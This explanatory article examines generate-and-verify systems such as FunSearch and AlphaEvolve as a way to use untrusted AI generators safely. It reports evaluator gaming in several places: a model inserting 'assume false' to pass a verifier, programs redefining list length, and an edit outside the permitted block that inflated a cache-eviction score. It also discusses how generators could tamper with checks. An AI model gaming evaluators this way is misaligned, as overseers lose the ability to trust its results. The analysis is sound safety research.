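# Generate-and-verify systems as a way to use machine creativity safely

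## How generating and checking are divided, and why that might be safe

A generate-and-verify system divides a task between a generator and an evaluator. The generator, usually a language model or some other search process, proposes candidates such as programs, proofs, chip layouts or crystals. The evaluator scores each candidate, or accepts or rejects it, and the system keeps only those that pass or score well. This division interests people who work on AI safety because the two parts need not be equally trustworthy. Language models produce fluent falsehoods, and a more capable model might pursue aims that nobody gave it. If a small, well-understood program checks such a model's output first, people may be able to use what the model invents without trusting the model.

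Most of these systems work in rounds. A typical one is *FunSearch*, which Google DeepMind built to search for mathematical constructions (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023). In each round, the system draws some programs from a pool, a language model writes new programs that build on them, an evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and the best go back into the pool.

Evaluators vary in strength. A verifier checks whether a candidate has a stated property and answers yes or no. The exact statement of that property is called the specification. When nobody can check the goal itself, engineers use a proxy evaluator, which measures something correlated with the goal, such as the estimated wire length of a chip that has not yet been built.

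### Why checking can cost less than finding

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The gap in effort between finding and checking grows quickly with the size of the number. RSA-250 is a 250-digit number from a list of challenge problems for the RSA encryption scheme. The team that factored it in 2020 reported, in an announcement hosted by the French computer science laboratory Loria, that the work took roughly 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years. Checking the result still takes one multiplication. In September 2026 Eric Lu announced that he had factored the 260-digit RSA-260, which Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, calls the largest RSA number factored so far. Anyone can check Lu's claim by multiplying his two factors, without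 knowing who he is or how he found them.

Finding a solution can take much longer than checking one because it requires search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates one after another and testing each. Such a generator is far too slow to be useful. Whether some cleverer method can always avoid that search is, roughly, the P versus NP question, which remains open. Everyday examples of problems that are easier to check than to solve are common, and Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* starts with sudoku and crossword puzzles.

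Many tasks, however, are not easier to check than to do. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) observes that when many answers are correct, producing one can be easier than judging someone else's. Its example is graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Anyone can draw two graphs that differ in structure by giving them different numbers of lines, but no one knows a fast method that decides for every pair of graphs whether they are the same network drawn in two ways.

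Negative answers can be harder to check than positive ones. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) discusses solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. If a solver finds one, it can print it and anyone can check it. If it reports that none exists (no attack path into a network, say), the user has nothing to check. The user can instead demand a certificate, a record of reasoning that a simple program can follow. Philipp gives a small example with four conditions on two statements x and y: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". If x is false, "x or y" requires y to be true, but then "x or not y" fails. If x is true, "not x or y" requires y to be true, but then "not x or not y" fails. No assignment works, and a checker can confirm this by following the steps without doing any search of its own. So a user can sometimes make a hard-to-check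 task easy to check by refusing every answer without a certificate, although this also rejects some correct answers.

The evidence that language models judge better than they write is weaker than the factoring example might suggest, so a language model is a much less reliable checker than multiplication. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, each model agreed with human graders on a larger share of steps than it had written correctly. That is a low bar, because a grader that approved every step would agree with the humans on exactly the share of steps that were correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026) collects less favourable findings, including a test on factual questions that found no gap between the two abilities and a study in which models seemed better at generating than at verifying.

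### The safety argument

The hope that checking makes an untrusted generator safe is an argument with three premises:

1. Soundness: the evaluator accepts nothing that lacks the specified property.
2. Coverage: the specification names every property that matters for the use to which the output is put.
3. Confinement: the generator affects the world only through candidates that the evaluator has accepted.
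4. Therefore, everything through which the generator affects the world has every property that matters.

The argument is valid, so if its premises hold, its conclusion holds whatever the generator's motives, intelligence or methods. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) states the idea in its boldest form. It proposes that even inscrutable AI systems should have to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend, and that people can validate these proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and its alignment status is whether it wants what people want). In March 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, compared a proof checker to an exam autograder, a program that can mark answers without assessing the student's character.

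But the case for safety depends entirely on the premises, and each of them can fail while the others hold, as the simple example of factoring shows.

Suppose that, to save time, the verifier for RSA-250 compares only the last three digits. The true factors pass because they end in 367 and 711, 367 × 711 is 260,937, and RSA-250 ends in 937. But about one in every 400 wrong pairs of large primes picked at random also passes. The verifier is unsound, so the user will sometimes get numbers that are not factors. Real verifiers have less obvious flaws. Philipp built a collection of checkers for solver certificates, with AI agents writing all the code and proofs, and along the way found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. When he tested deliberately damaged versions of his own checker, one with its exit commands swapped still passed formal verification, even though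 it printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate. The proof covered the checking but not the printing, until he extended it to cover both. For this reason engineers speak of the trusted base, meaning all the software, hardware and assumptions that must be right for a verdict to be reliable.

A verifier that does the full multiplication can still accept a worthless answer if its specification is careless. If the specification asks for "two whole numbers whose product is RSA-250", the number 1 and RSA-250 itself satisfy it. The verifier has made no mistake, but the specification omitted the requirement that both factors exceed 1. Better checking cannot repair this failure of coverage. Philipp freezes his specifications after review so that the agents that write the code cannot weaken them, but he concedes that one can freeze a wrong specification just as easily.

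Finally, suppose that the specification is complete, the multiplication is exact, and the generator gets the factors by breaking into the computer of somebody who already has them. The factors are correct and the verifier rightly accepts them, but it doesn't examine how the generator got them. The harm happened because nobody confined the generator. Confinement can also fail when a generator can edit the check or the record of the verdict. Philipp attacked his own system with planted defects and found that the checkers, which had a mathematical guarantee, stopped every attack, while the ordinary tools that enforce the process around them had six gaps. He fixed the gaps, but those tools still run under the agents' own account, so an agent that set out to disable them could do it.

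One might object that coverage assumes most of what the argument sets out to prove. If the specification already includes every property that matters, including the absence of every harm, then anything that satisfies it is safe by assumption. This is a small assumption for a pair of factors, since two numbers can do little harm beyond being wrong, although they could be used to decrypt someone's mail. A thousand-line program can do many things its specification doesn't cover, and a hostile generator could choose whichever passing candidate does the most damage in those ways. The objection doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that the argument depends on a complete specification and is therefore strongest where outputs are simple and have few uses.

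Nor does anything in it promise useful results. A generator that proposes nothing acceptable satisfies all three conditions.

### Gaming the evaluator

Evaluator gaming, also known as reward hacking, happens when a candidate scores well by exploiting a gap in the evaluator. For example, the pair 1 and 937 always passes the three-digit check. Philipp cites a model that learned to get programs past a formal verifier by inserting the statement "assume false", from which anything follows.

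Such cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people wanted when they optimise hard for it. This can happen because a measure that works well for ordinary candidates may work badly for extreme ones, which optimisation tends to select.

Selecting candidates with an imperfect evaluator can go wrong even when nothing is trying to deceive it. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) show this in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* with a deliberately small experiment, in which the task was to recover a hidden program of four arithmetic operations. An exact evaluator ran each candidate on eight inputs and counted the matches. A proxy evaluator, trained on 1,000 scored examples per task, used only surface features such as which operations occurred. They drew N random candidates and kept the one that an evaluator ranked highest. With the exact evaluator, the average share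 of matches rose from 0.08 for a single candidate to 0.83 for the best of 2,048. With the proxy, the proxy's own score kept climbing, but the true share peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, barely above where it began. In a larger version, the true score levelled off instead of falling, so the decline is not inevitable. Neither version involved an adversary, so selection alone caused the problem in both.

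That experiment used filtering, which samples from a generator with fixed weights and keeps the outputs that the evaluator accepts or ranks highest. Training on verifier reward changes the weights so that the generator produces more of what the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator accepts some bad outputs, this training rewards the generator for producing them.

### The arithmetic of false acceptance

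A false acceptance occurs when the evaluator accepts a candidate that does not do what was wanted. A small rate of false acceptance does more harm when correct candidates are rare, and the harm grows faster with rarity than most people would guess.

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, and suppose the evaluator accepts all of these. Let f be the share of wrong candidates that it also accepts. Then the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

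p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose an evaluator checks 100,000 candidates and accepts 1 in 1,000 of the wrong ones (f = 1/1,000). If 1 in 100 candidates is correct, it accepts 1,000 correct candidates and 99 wrong ones, so about 91% of what it accepts is correct. On a harder problem, where only 1 in 100,000 is correct, the same evaluator accepts one correct candidate and about 100 wrong ones, so only about 1% of what it accepts is correct. To get back to 91% on the harder problem, f would have to fall to about one in a million.

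| Correct candidates | f = 1 in 100 | f = 1 in 1,000 | f = 1 in 1,000,000 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 91% | 100% |

This matters for machine creativity in particular, because the discoveries people most want are the ones that almost no candidate achieves.

Drawing more candidates does not make an accepted candidate more likely to be correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses drawing N independent candidates and submitting one at random from those the verifier accepts. The chance that the submitted candidate is correct equals the share given by the formula above, multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts anything. With p at 1 in 100,000 and f at 1 in 1,000, a run of 5,000 candidates has a better than 99% chance of producing one that passes, but a candidate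 that passes is still wrong about 99 times in 100. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already concluded that an imperfect verifier caps the accuracy of resampling at any budget.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming tasks, using the tasks' original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether accepted programs were correct. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One accepted program also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests could not detect because they contained only whole numbers. They also weighed the harm of wrong programs against the benefit of correct ones. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best policy for all four models in that comparison was to stop after at most five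 attempts, even if computing was free. The easy tasks are solved in the first few attempts, leaving hard tasks, on which an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

The formula treats f as a fixed property of the evaluator, but f also depends on the generator. On the same kind of programming tasks, Iyengar finds that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger one (both are old models by now). Stroebl and colleagues report that accepted programs from weaker models are more often wrong. Both findings can be true because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so p is higher and most of what passes is right, even though its mistakes are more plausible and pass more often. On problems at the edge of a strong model's ability, p is small again, so the higher f means that more of what passes is wrong. A generator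 that has learned to game the evaluator is worse still, since nearly all of its wrong candidates may pass.

Only a checker with f = 0 is exempt from this arithmetic. Stroebl and colleagues put proof checkers in this class, arguing that a proof which passes is guaranteed to be correct. That is true of the logical rules a proof checker applies, but the programs that apply them can have defects, and Philipp found defects in programs of just this sort. A rare defect may never matter if the generator searches at random, but a generator under strong pressure to get something accepted can find the defect once and then use it every time.

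## FunSearch: programs scored by an exact check

FunSearch is the historical starting point for systems that pair a language model with an evaluator to find new results. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that FunSearch had broken a record on a well-known open problem in mathematics. Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit Lehman and colleagues with first showing, in 2022, that a loop of proposing and scoring can keep improving its own output. That earlier loop wrote code for virtual robots that travel as far as possible across simulated terrain. FunSearch applied the same kind of loop to a question that mathematicians already cared about. In the manuscript that *Nature* accepted, Romera-Paredes and colleagues called their results the first discoveries made for established open problems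 using language models, but in the published text they claim only that such discoveries are possible.

### The cap set problem

A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three distinct members sum to zero modulo 3. A sum is zero modulo 3 when each of its entries is divisible by 3. Geometrically, no three members lie on a line in a grid where lines that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one.

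In two dimensions there are nine vectors, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Four vectors contain four triples, so the check is short:

- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

None of the sums is (0,0). Adding (2,2) would create one that is, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3. Adding any other fifth vector would also create such a sum, and four vectors is the maximum in two dimensions.

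Mathematicians know the maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors. *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later search system, estimates that a brute-force search would have to cover about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 of them.

Checking one such choice is easy. A set of 512 vectors contains about 22 million triples, but a computer doesn't have to test each one. For any two distinct vectors x and y, exactly one vector z makes x + y + z zero, namely −(x + y) modulo 3, and z always differs from both. So it is enough to compute z for each pair and check whether it is in the set. There are 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, which an ordinary computer can check almost instantly. This covers every possible failure, so if no pair's z is in the set, the set is a cap set. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) makes the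 same point in terms of logic, noting that being a cap set is a decidable property of a finite object, so a finite calculation settles it.

The calculation can show that a cap set of size 512 exists, but not that a larger one is impossible. All of FunSearch's cap set results are therefore lower bounds on the maximum size.

### How the search works

The user first writes a program that is complete except for one function. For cap sets, the fixed part, or skeleton, computes a priority for every vector, then goes through the vectors from highest priority to lowest, adding each one to the set unless it would complete a forbidden triple. An evaluator confirms that the result is a cap set and returns its size as the score. Only the function that assigns the priorities evolves, and its first version returns 0 for every vector.

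A language model writes the new versions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a coding model from Google's PaLM 2 family, and kept its weights fixed. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, labelled v0 and v1, with the lower-scoring one first. The prompt ends with the heading of an empty function, v2, which the model fills in. The model can pick up what the two earlier versions have in common and extend it. The researchers chose a fast model over a better one because they needed on the order of a million samples. They doubt that the model used much context about the problem, and regard it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with "occasionally interesting ideas".

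Evaluators then run each new program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. For cap sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues allowed 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. The system discards programs that crash, exceed the limits, produce invalid output or merely call an earlier version of the function. It stores the others in a database with their scores.

The database consists of ten islands, separate populations that all start from the same trivial program. Every four hours the system empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. A single population tends to get stuck with programs that no small change improves, but with ten islands the search can continue even if some get stuck.

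Within an island, programs with identical scores on all inputs form a cluster. The chance of drawing a prompt's programs from cluster i is proportional to

exp(sᵢ / T),

where sᵢ is the cluster's score and T is a temperature. T starts at 0.1 and falls towards zero as the island accumulates 30,000 programs, after which it resets. At T = 0.1, a cluster whose cap set has one more vector than another's is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to supply a program. The best clusters therefore dominate the prompts, and variety has to come largely from the islands. Inside the chosen cluster, the system favours shorter programs.

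### Results and ablations

The largest previously known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 members. FunSearch found one with 512 in four of 140 runs. It matched the best known sizes in dimensions three to seven.

Mathematicians also want to know how fast cₙ, the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, grows with n. The growth rate C is the upper limit of cₙ^(1/n). The 512-vector set by itself gives only C ≥ 2.181. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) had already given a better bound of 2.2180. The team therefore searched instead for admissible sets, which are collections of vectors that describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. The vectors all have the same number of non-zero entries, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three vectors must also have a coordinate where their values are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2 in some order. These searches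 were easier. All 15 runs beat the old bound, and the best raised it to 2.2202. The best upper bound is about 2.756, so the true value of C is still far from settled.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They ran each version five times on the task of finding a complete admissible set of 3,003 vectors in 15 dimensions.

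| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| FunSearch with Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| Only the starting prompt, with no evolution | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to tell two successes from none with any confidence. The average set sizes are more informative, and performance suffered particularly without evolution or the skeleton. The version without evolution only filters programs generated from a single prompt, so an exact evaluator alone was not enough to get the result from this model. StarCoder still found sets large enough to beat the old growth bound. Random edits did worse, although the team had tuned them with knowledge of FunSearch's best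 programs. They never came within 240 vectors of the complete set, even after more than 50 million programs.

The team also tried a conventional solver, splitting each problem into 1,024 parts and running each part for at least 50 hours. Without extra constraints, the solver found only the smallest of the five admissible sets compared, while FunSearch found four. FunSearch used about two million samples, which the team estimated would cost $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud. A later paper, *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), puts the cost of all its FunSearch experiments at only about $10 and reports no visible gain from larger models.

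### What people got from reading the programs

The evaluator scored the sets, but some of the progress came from people reading the programs that built them. One program for an admissible set in 12 dimensions treated the coordinates as four groups of three. The researchers found that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. Fewer than 1% of complete admissible sets of that kind have this symmetry. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, a much smaller space, and this produced the larger improvements in the growth bound. Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician on the team, said in the article by Fawzi and Romera Paredes that he learns something when he studies FunSearch's solutions.

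To make that program easier to read, the team added a proxy for readability to the score and evolved the program further. They counted the vectors that the program gave a high priority but the skeleton had to leave out, reasoning that a program with fewer such vectors describes its set more directly. They then subtracted one millionth of this count from the size of the set. Because the 12-dimensional space has only 531,441 vectors, the penalty was always smaller than the value of one vector. The proxy could therefore only break ties between sets of equal size, a limit that few designers who mix an exact score with a proxy can guarantee.

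The 512-vector set still gives the best known lower bound in eight dimensions, according to *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026). Starting from a 236-vector cap set that Calderbank and Fishburn published in 1994, Holden builds one with 1,104 vectors in nine dimensions, where the previous record was 1,082. Two layers of the new set are the FunSearch set in different coordinates, which he confirmed by applying the published rule to all 6,561 vectors and comparing the results exactly. He also gives a written proof that his construction works, so the existence of a 512-vector cap set no longer depends on a computer check.

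His result also bears on how inventive the discovery was. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had noticed that their set resembled Hill's 112-vector set from 1973, and a suitable construction does turn Hill's set into theirs. But nobody had published that construction before FunSearch found the set. ZeHua Lu's 2026 preprint *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, which awaits review, lists later improvements of the growth bound to 2.2203 and 2.22175 and claims 2.2292.

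### Bin packing: an exact score on chosen instances

In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must place each in a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule called best fit puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch started from that rule and evolved the function that ranks the bins.

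FunSearch evolved one heuristic (a rule of thumb for placing items) on 20 instances of 120 items each, with sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. It evolved another on five instances of 5,000 items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe as close to many real scheduling problems. They then tested both heuristics on new instances and measured the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded a theoretical minimum.

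| Test instances | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Even sizes, 120 items | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Even sizes, 1,000 items | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull sizes, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull sizes, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

These counts are as exact as the cap set check, because a program can confirm that every item went into a bin with room for it and then count the bins. But people want a packing heuristic for items that have not arrived yet, and the count doesn't guarantee how well it will pack those. Good results on fresh samples are reasonable statistical evidence only if future items come from the same distribution.

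*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested how the heuristics perform on other data, comparing ten of them on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall. FunSearch's best heuristic for evenly distributed item sizes came second, and a simpler one evolved on the same training instances came eighth. The Weibull heuristic used the most excess bins on every dataset, including one with item sizes from a Weibull distribution, and won only one instance. In FunSearch's defence, Fawzi and Romera Paredes had advertised programs tailored to particular data, so some loss on other data is unsurprising. But a user who saw only the original scores would have had no warning of how large the loss could be.

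The heuristic for evenly distributed item sizes shows why such programs do poorly outside the conditions they were evolved for. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what its if-then rules do. It looks first for a bin where the item would leave a gap of at most 7. If there is none, it takes the first bin where the item would leave more than 21. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 75 units free and the next is empty. Best fit chooses the first bin and leaves a gap of 15, which can never be filled because no item is smaller than 20. The evolved heuristic opens the empty bin and keeps the 75 units for an item that fits better. This works well if no small items come and many items are still to arrive. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit does better on average when there are fewer than about 90 items.

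They also wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers that beats the evolved heuristics and works on a wider range of instances. They dispute that FunSearch made a discovery here, because they know of no earlier research on uniform distributions with a minimum size above zero, or on Weibull sizes, and so there was no established record to break. This objection doesn't apply to the cap set result, because mathematicians had been trying to beat 496 for years.

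For cap sets, the user needs only the list of vectors, so the function that produced them can be useless in any other dimension. For bin packing, the user needs the function itself and will run it on inputs on which it was never evaluated. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* describes poor generalisation as the usual outcome when FunSearch trains programs on fixed instances, and gives the example of a program for a 9 × 9 grid that does badly on larger grids. So even an error-free score on sample instances is a proxy evaluator for performance in use. As precautions, Romera-Paredes and colleagues selected heuristics on separate validation instances and excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins, since these might not carry over to larger problems.

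### Soundness, coverage and confinement

The cap set search meets the soundness condition about as well as any real system can. The check is a loop over pairs, so a sceptic can write another version in any programming language and run it on the published vectors. They need to trust only arithmetic modulo 3 and a working computer. Success was so rare that even a small error rate in the check would have mattered. If each of the 140 runs drew a million programs, wrongly accepting one in a thousand would have produced about 140,000 false records alongside the four successful runs.

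The growth bound requires a little more trust because it depends on two theorems as well as a check of 237,984 vectors. The first theorem shows that such a collection of vectors yields large cap sets. The second let the team search for compact descriptions of symmetric sets instead of the sets themselves. Mathematicians proved both theorems, but an error in either would undermine the bound even if the check were perfect.

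The skeleton gives further protection because the priority function only ranks vectors, and the skeleton leaves out any vector that would complete a forbidden triple. A badly written function can therefore make the cap set small but not invalid. A hostile function might get around this, because it runs in the same program as the code that computes the score, and the system accepts whatever number the sandbox returns. Nobody has reported that this happened, and a function that inflated its score could not have produced 512 vectors that pass an independent check.

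Coverage is nearly complete too, mostly because of the problem itself. Mathematicians had settled the definition of a cap set long before anyone gave the problem to a language model. To count for the record, the vectors only have to be distinct, have eight entries each and contain no forbidden triple. A list of vectors also has few harmful uses that a specification would need to rule out. A packing heuristic in a data centre can fail its users in many more ways, and the number of bins it uses on a few training instances measures only one of them.

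Confinement is the weakest of the three. The evaluator has to run a program to score it, so even the programs it rejects have already acted on a computer. Only the sandbox limits what they can do, and a sandbox is ordinary engineering with no mathematical guarantee. The sandbox in the original experiments was part of Google DeepMind's internal systems, so outsiders who use the published code must arrange their own. The generator also influenced the world through the researchers who read its programs, and no exact check covered that influence. In this case, reading the programs led the researchers to a useful symmetry, which they then tested separately.

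Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch works best when there is an efficient evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a skeleton with one part left to evolve. They put theorem proving outside its scope because it was unclear how to give an unfinished proof a useful score. The efficient evaluator matters most for trust, while the graded score mainly helps the search. The skeleton helps with both, because it improved the results and left the model very little room to do anything except rank vectors. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor system, lets its models change far more of the program.

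The generator also posed little challenge for the evaluator. The team set out to guard against confabulation, a model's tendency to state plausible falsehoods, and an exact check rejects false cap sets however plausible they look. Codey, a 2023 coding model, saw two short functions at a time, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it was trying to get a bad answer past the evaluator.

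## AlphaEvolve: search against evaluators that users write

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, applies the same cycle of proposing, scoring and selecting to whole programs. The May 2025 announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes the system as applicable to any problem that an algorithm can solve and a program can check. The cap set problem had a settled definition and was simple to check, but AlphaEvolve's users have to supply their own evaluators, often for questions that nobody has posed to a computer before. Soundness and coverage therefore depend on each user's code, which can score tens of thousands of programs in a single run.

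### From one function to a whole program

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe the three things a user supplies: a problem statement in ordinary language, a first program that solves the problem badly, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function. Its language models improve the program by writing diffs, which list changes to particular passages, so they don't have to rewrite the whole program. Gemini Flash, a fast model, supplies many ideas, and Gemini Pro, a stronger one, supplies fewer but better ones. A run can last several days, and the programs often grow to thousands of lines.

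Users may want to keep part of a program fixed. In OpenEvolve, an unofficial open-source version of AlphaEvolve, they put comments in the code to mark the block that may evolve.

These systems test programs in stages to avoid wasting computing on hopeless ones. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to look for ways to save memory in language models. Their evaluator first checked that a program was valid Python, then ran it on a small sample of test questions. Only programs that scored at least 45 out of 100 went on to a larger sample. About a third of the programs reached it.

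When the evaluation function returns several scores, AlphaEvolve reports the best program for each score. A user can track speed and accuracy separately, or add a count of broken rules as another score.

This freedom means the evaluator has to check more. FunSearch's skeleton guarded against invalid cap sets, but an AlphaEvolve program can construct the whole answer, so the evaluator has to check for every way that answer might be wrong.

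### Results and release

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with complex entries using 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications, so applying it at two levels to the 4 × 4 case takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. Nobody needs to trust that program, because anyone can confirm the method by expanding the algebra.

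Many of the other gains are small. *Why Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve incremental math and server wins could signal future* (Buntz, 2025) reports figures for packing hexagons and for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a 1955 question about the differences between two sets of numbers. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) gives the figures for packing circles.

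| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4 × 4 complex matrices (fewer is better) | 49 | 48 |
| Side of a hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1 (shorter is better) | 3.943 | 3.931 |
| Upper bound in the minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
| Total of the radii of 26 circles in a square of side 1 (higher is better) | 2.6340 | 2.6358 |

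Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems. A new rule for scheduling work in its data centres recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average, and a faster matrix routine cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a routine that many language models run on graphics processors, by up to 32.5%, and it proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit in a Google chip. Google made these measurements itself. The scheduling rule resembles FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics, which did badly on unfamiliar data, but it had already run in production for over a year when Google announced it, which is much better evidence than a score on sample instances.

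In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematicians Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, reported AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on it for several. For some problems, it also turned results for a few input values into a formula for all input values. No finite number of tests can confirm such a formula, so an evaluator that only tests individual cases is not enough. The team also combined AlphaEvolve with Deep Think and AlphaProof, two other Google systems that can generate proofs.

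Google Cloud began a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025, announced in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). It opened the system to all its customers on 9 July 2026. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) explains that customers provide a baseline algorithm and their goals. One company that already used the system, the chemistry software maker Schrödinger, roughly quadrupled the speed of its learned models of the forces between atoms, according to Google DeepMind (2026). *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) suggests microchips and delivery networks as further uses. An evaluator for a delivery network has to predict traffic and demand, which is very different from checking a list of vectors.

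### High scores for the wrong reason

Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments on their own research problems over three months. Several of the mathematicians published papers on what they found. But evaluator gaming was a frequent failure, and one participant said that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". Another found that a program had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". An evaluator that measures the length of such a list gets whatever number the program's code returns. It would be safer to have the program write its answer as plain text, then read the text back and count the items.

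Poudel and colleagues describe a similar failure in more detail. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache can take up as much memory as the model itself, so engineers look for rules that discard the entries least likely to matter. Two of the team's searches produced rules that supposedly discarded 88% of the cache. With these rules, the model scored 95.6 on a test of long prompts, compared with 95.7 with the full cache.

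The scores were suspiciously close, so Poudel and colleagues checked which entries the rules kept, and found that they kept all of them. The original code arranged the entries so that the k most important came last, then took the last k. An edit had deleted the five characters that took the last k, so the program returned the whole list, and the evaluator did not check how many entries were returned. After the team restored the missing characters, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0. The team's best genuine rule scored 84.6, and the best existing method in the comparison scored 70.6.

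The evaluator now requires rules of this kind to produce exactly the permitted number of entries, with no duplicates and none out of range. It treats any violation as an invalid output instead of giving it a low score.

The same deletion appeared in a longer run, this time in code outside the block that was allowed to evolve. By iteration 1,073, that run had found a rule that scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the cache. At iteration 1,264, a program that discarded nothing scored 95.6 and replaced it as the best, and the search did not keep the genuine rule. Poudel and colleagues had assumed that OpenEvolve enforced the markers around the editable block, but its standard prompt did not mention them to the model, and the code that applied the edits did not reject changes outside them.

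The generator in these runs was a fairly small open model, and it need not have intended to deceive. A language model that edits code many hundreds of times will sometimes delete something important. Usually the damaged program scores lower and the search drops it, but here the evaluator gave it the highest score.

### How much a small tolerance is worth

Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, so two circles that touch exactly may seem to overlap slightly after rounding. Evaluators for geometry problems often allow small errors for this reason, and a search can exploit that allowance to get a higher score.

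One packing problem is to fit 27 circles of any size into a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. D. W. Cantrell had held the record, 2.685350, since 2011. In August 2026, Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) reported that a solver written by an agent built on Anthropic's Claude had reached 2.685979, an improvement of about 0.023%. Cognizant says that Packomania, the website that keeps these records, has accepted the result.

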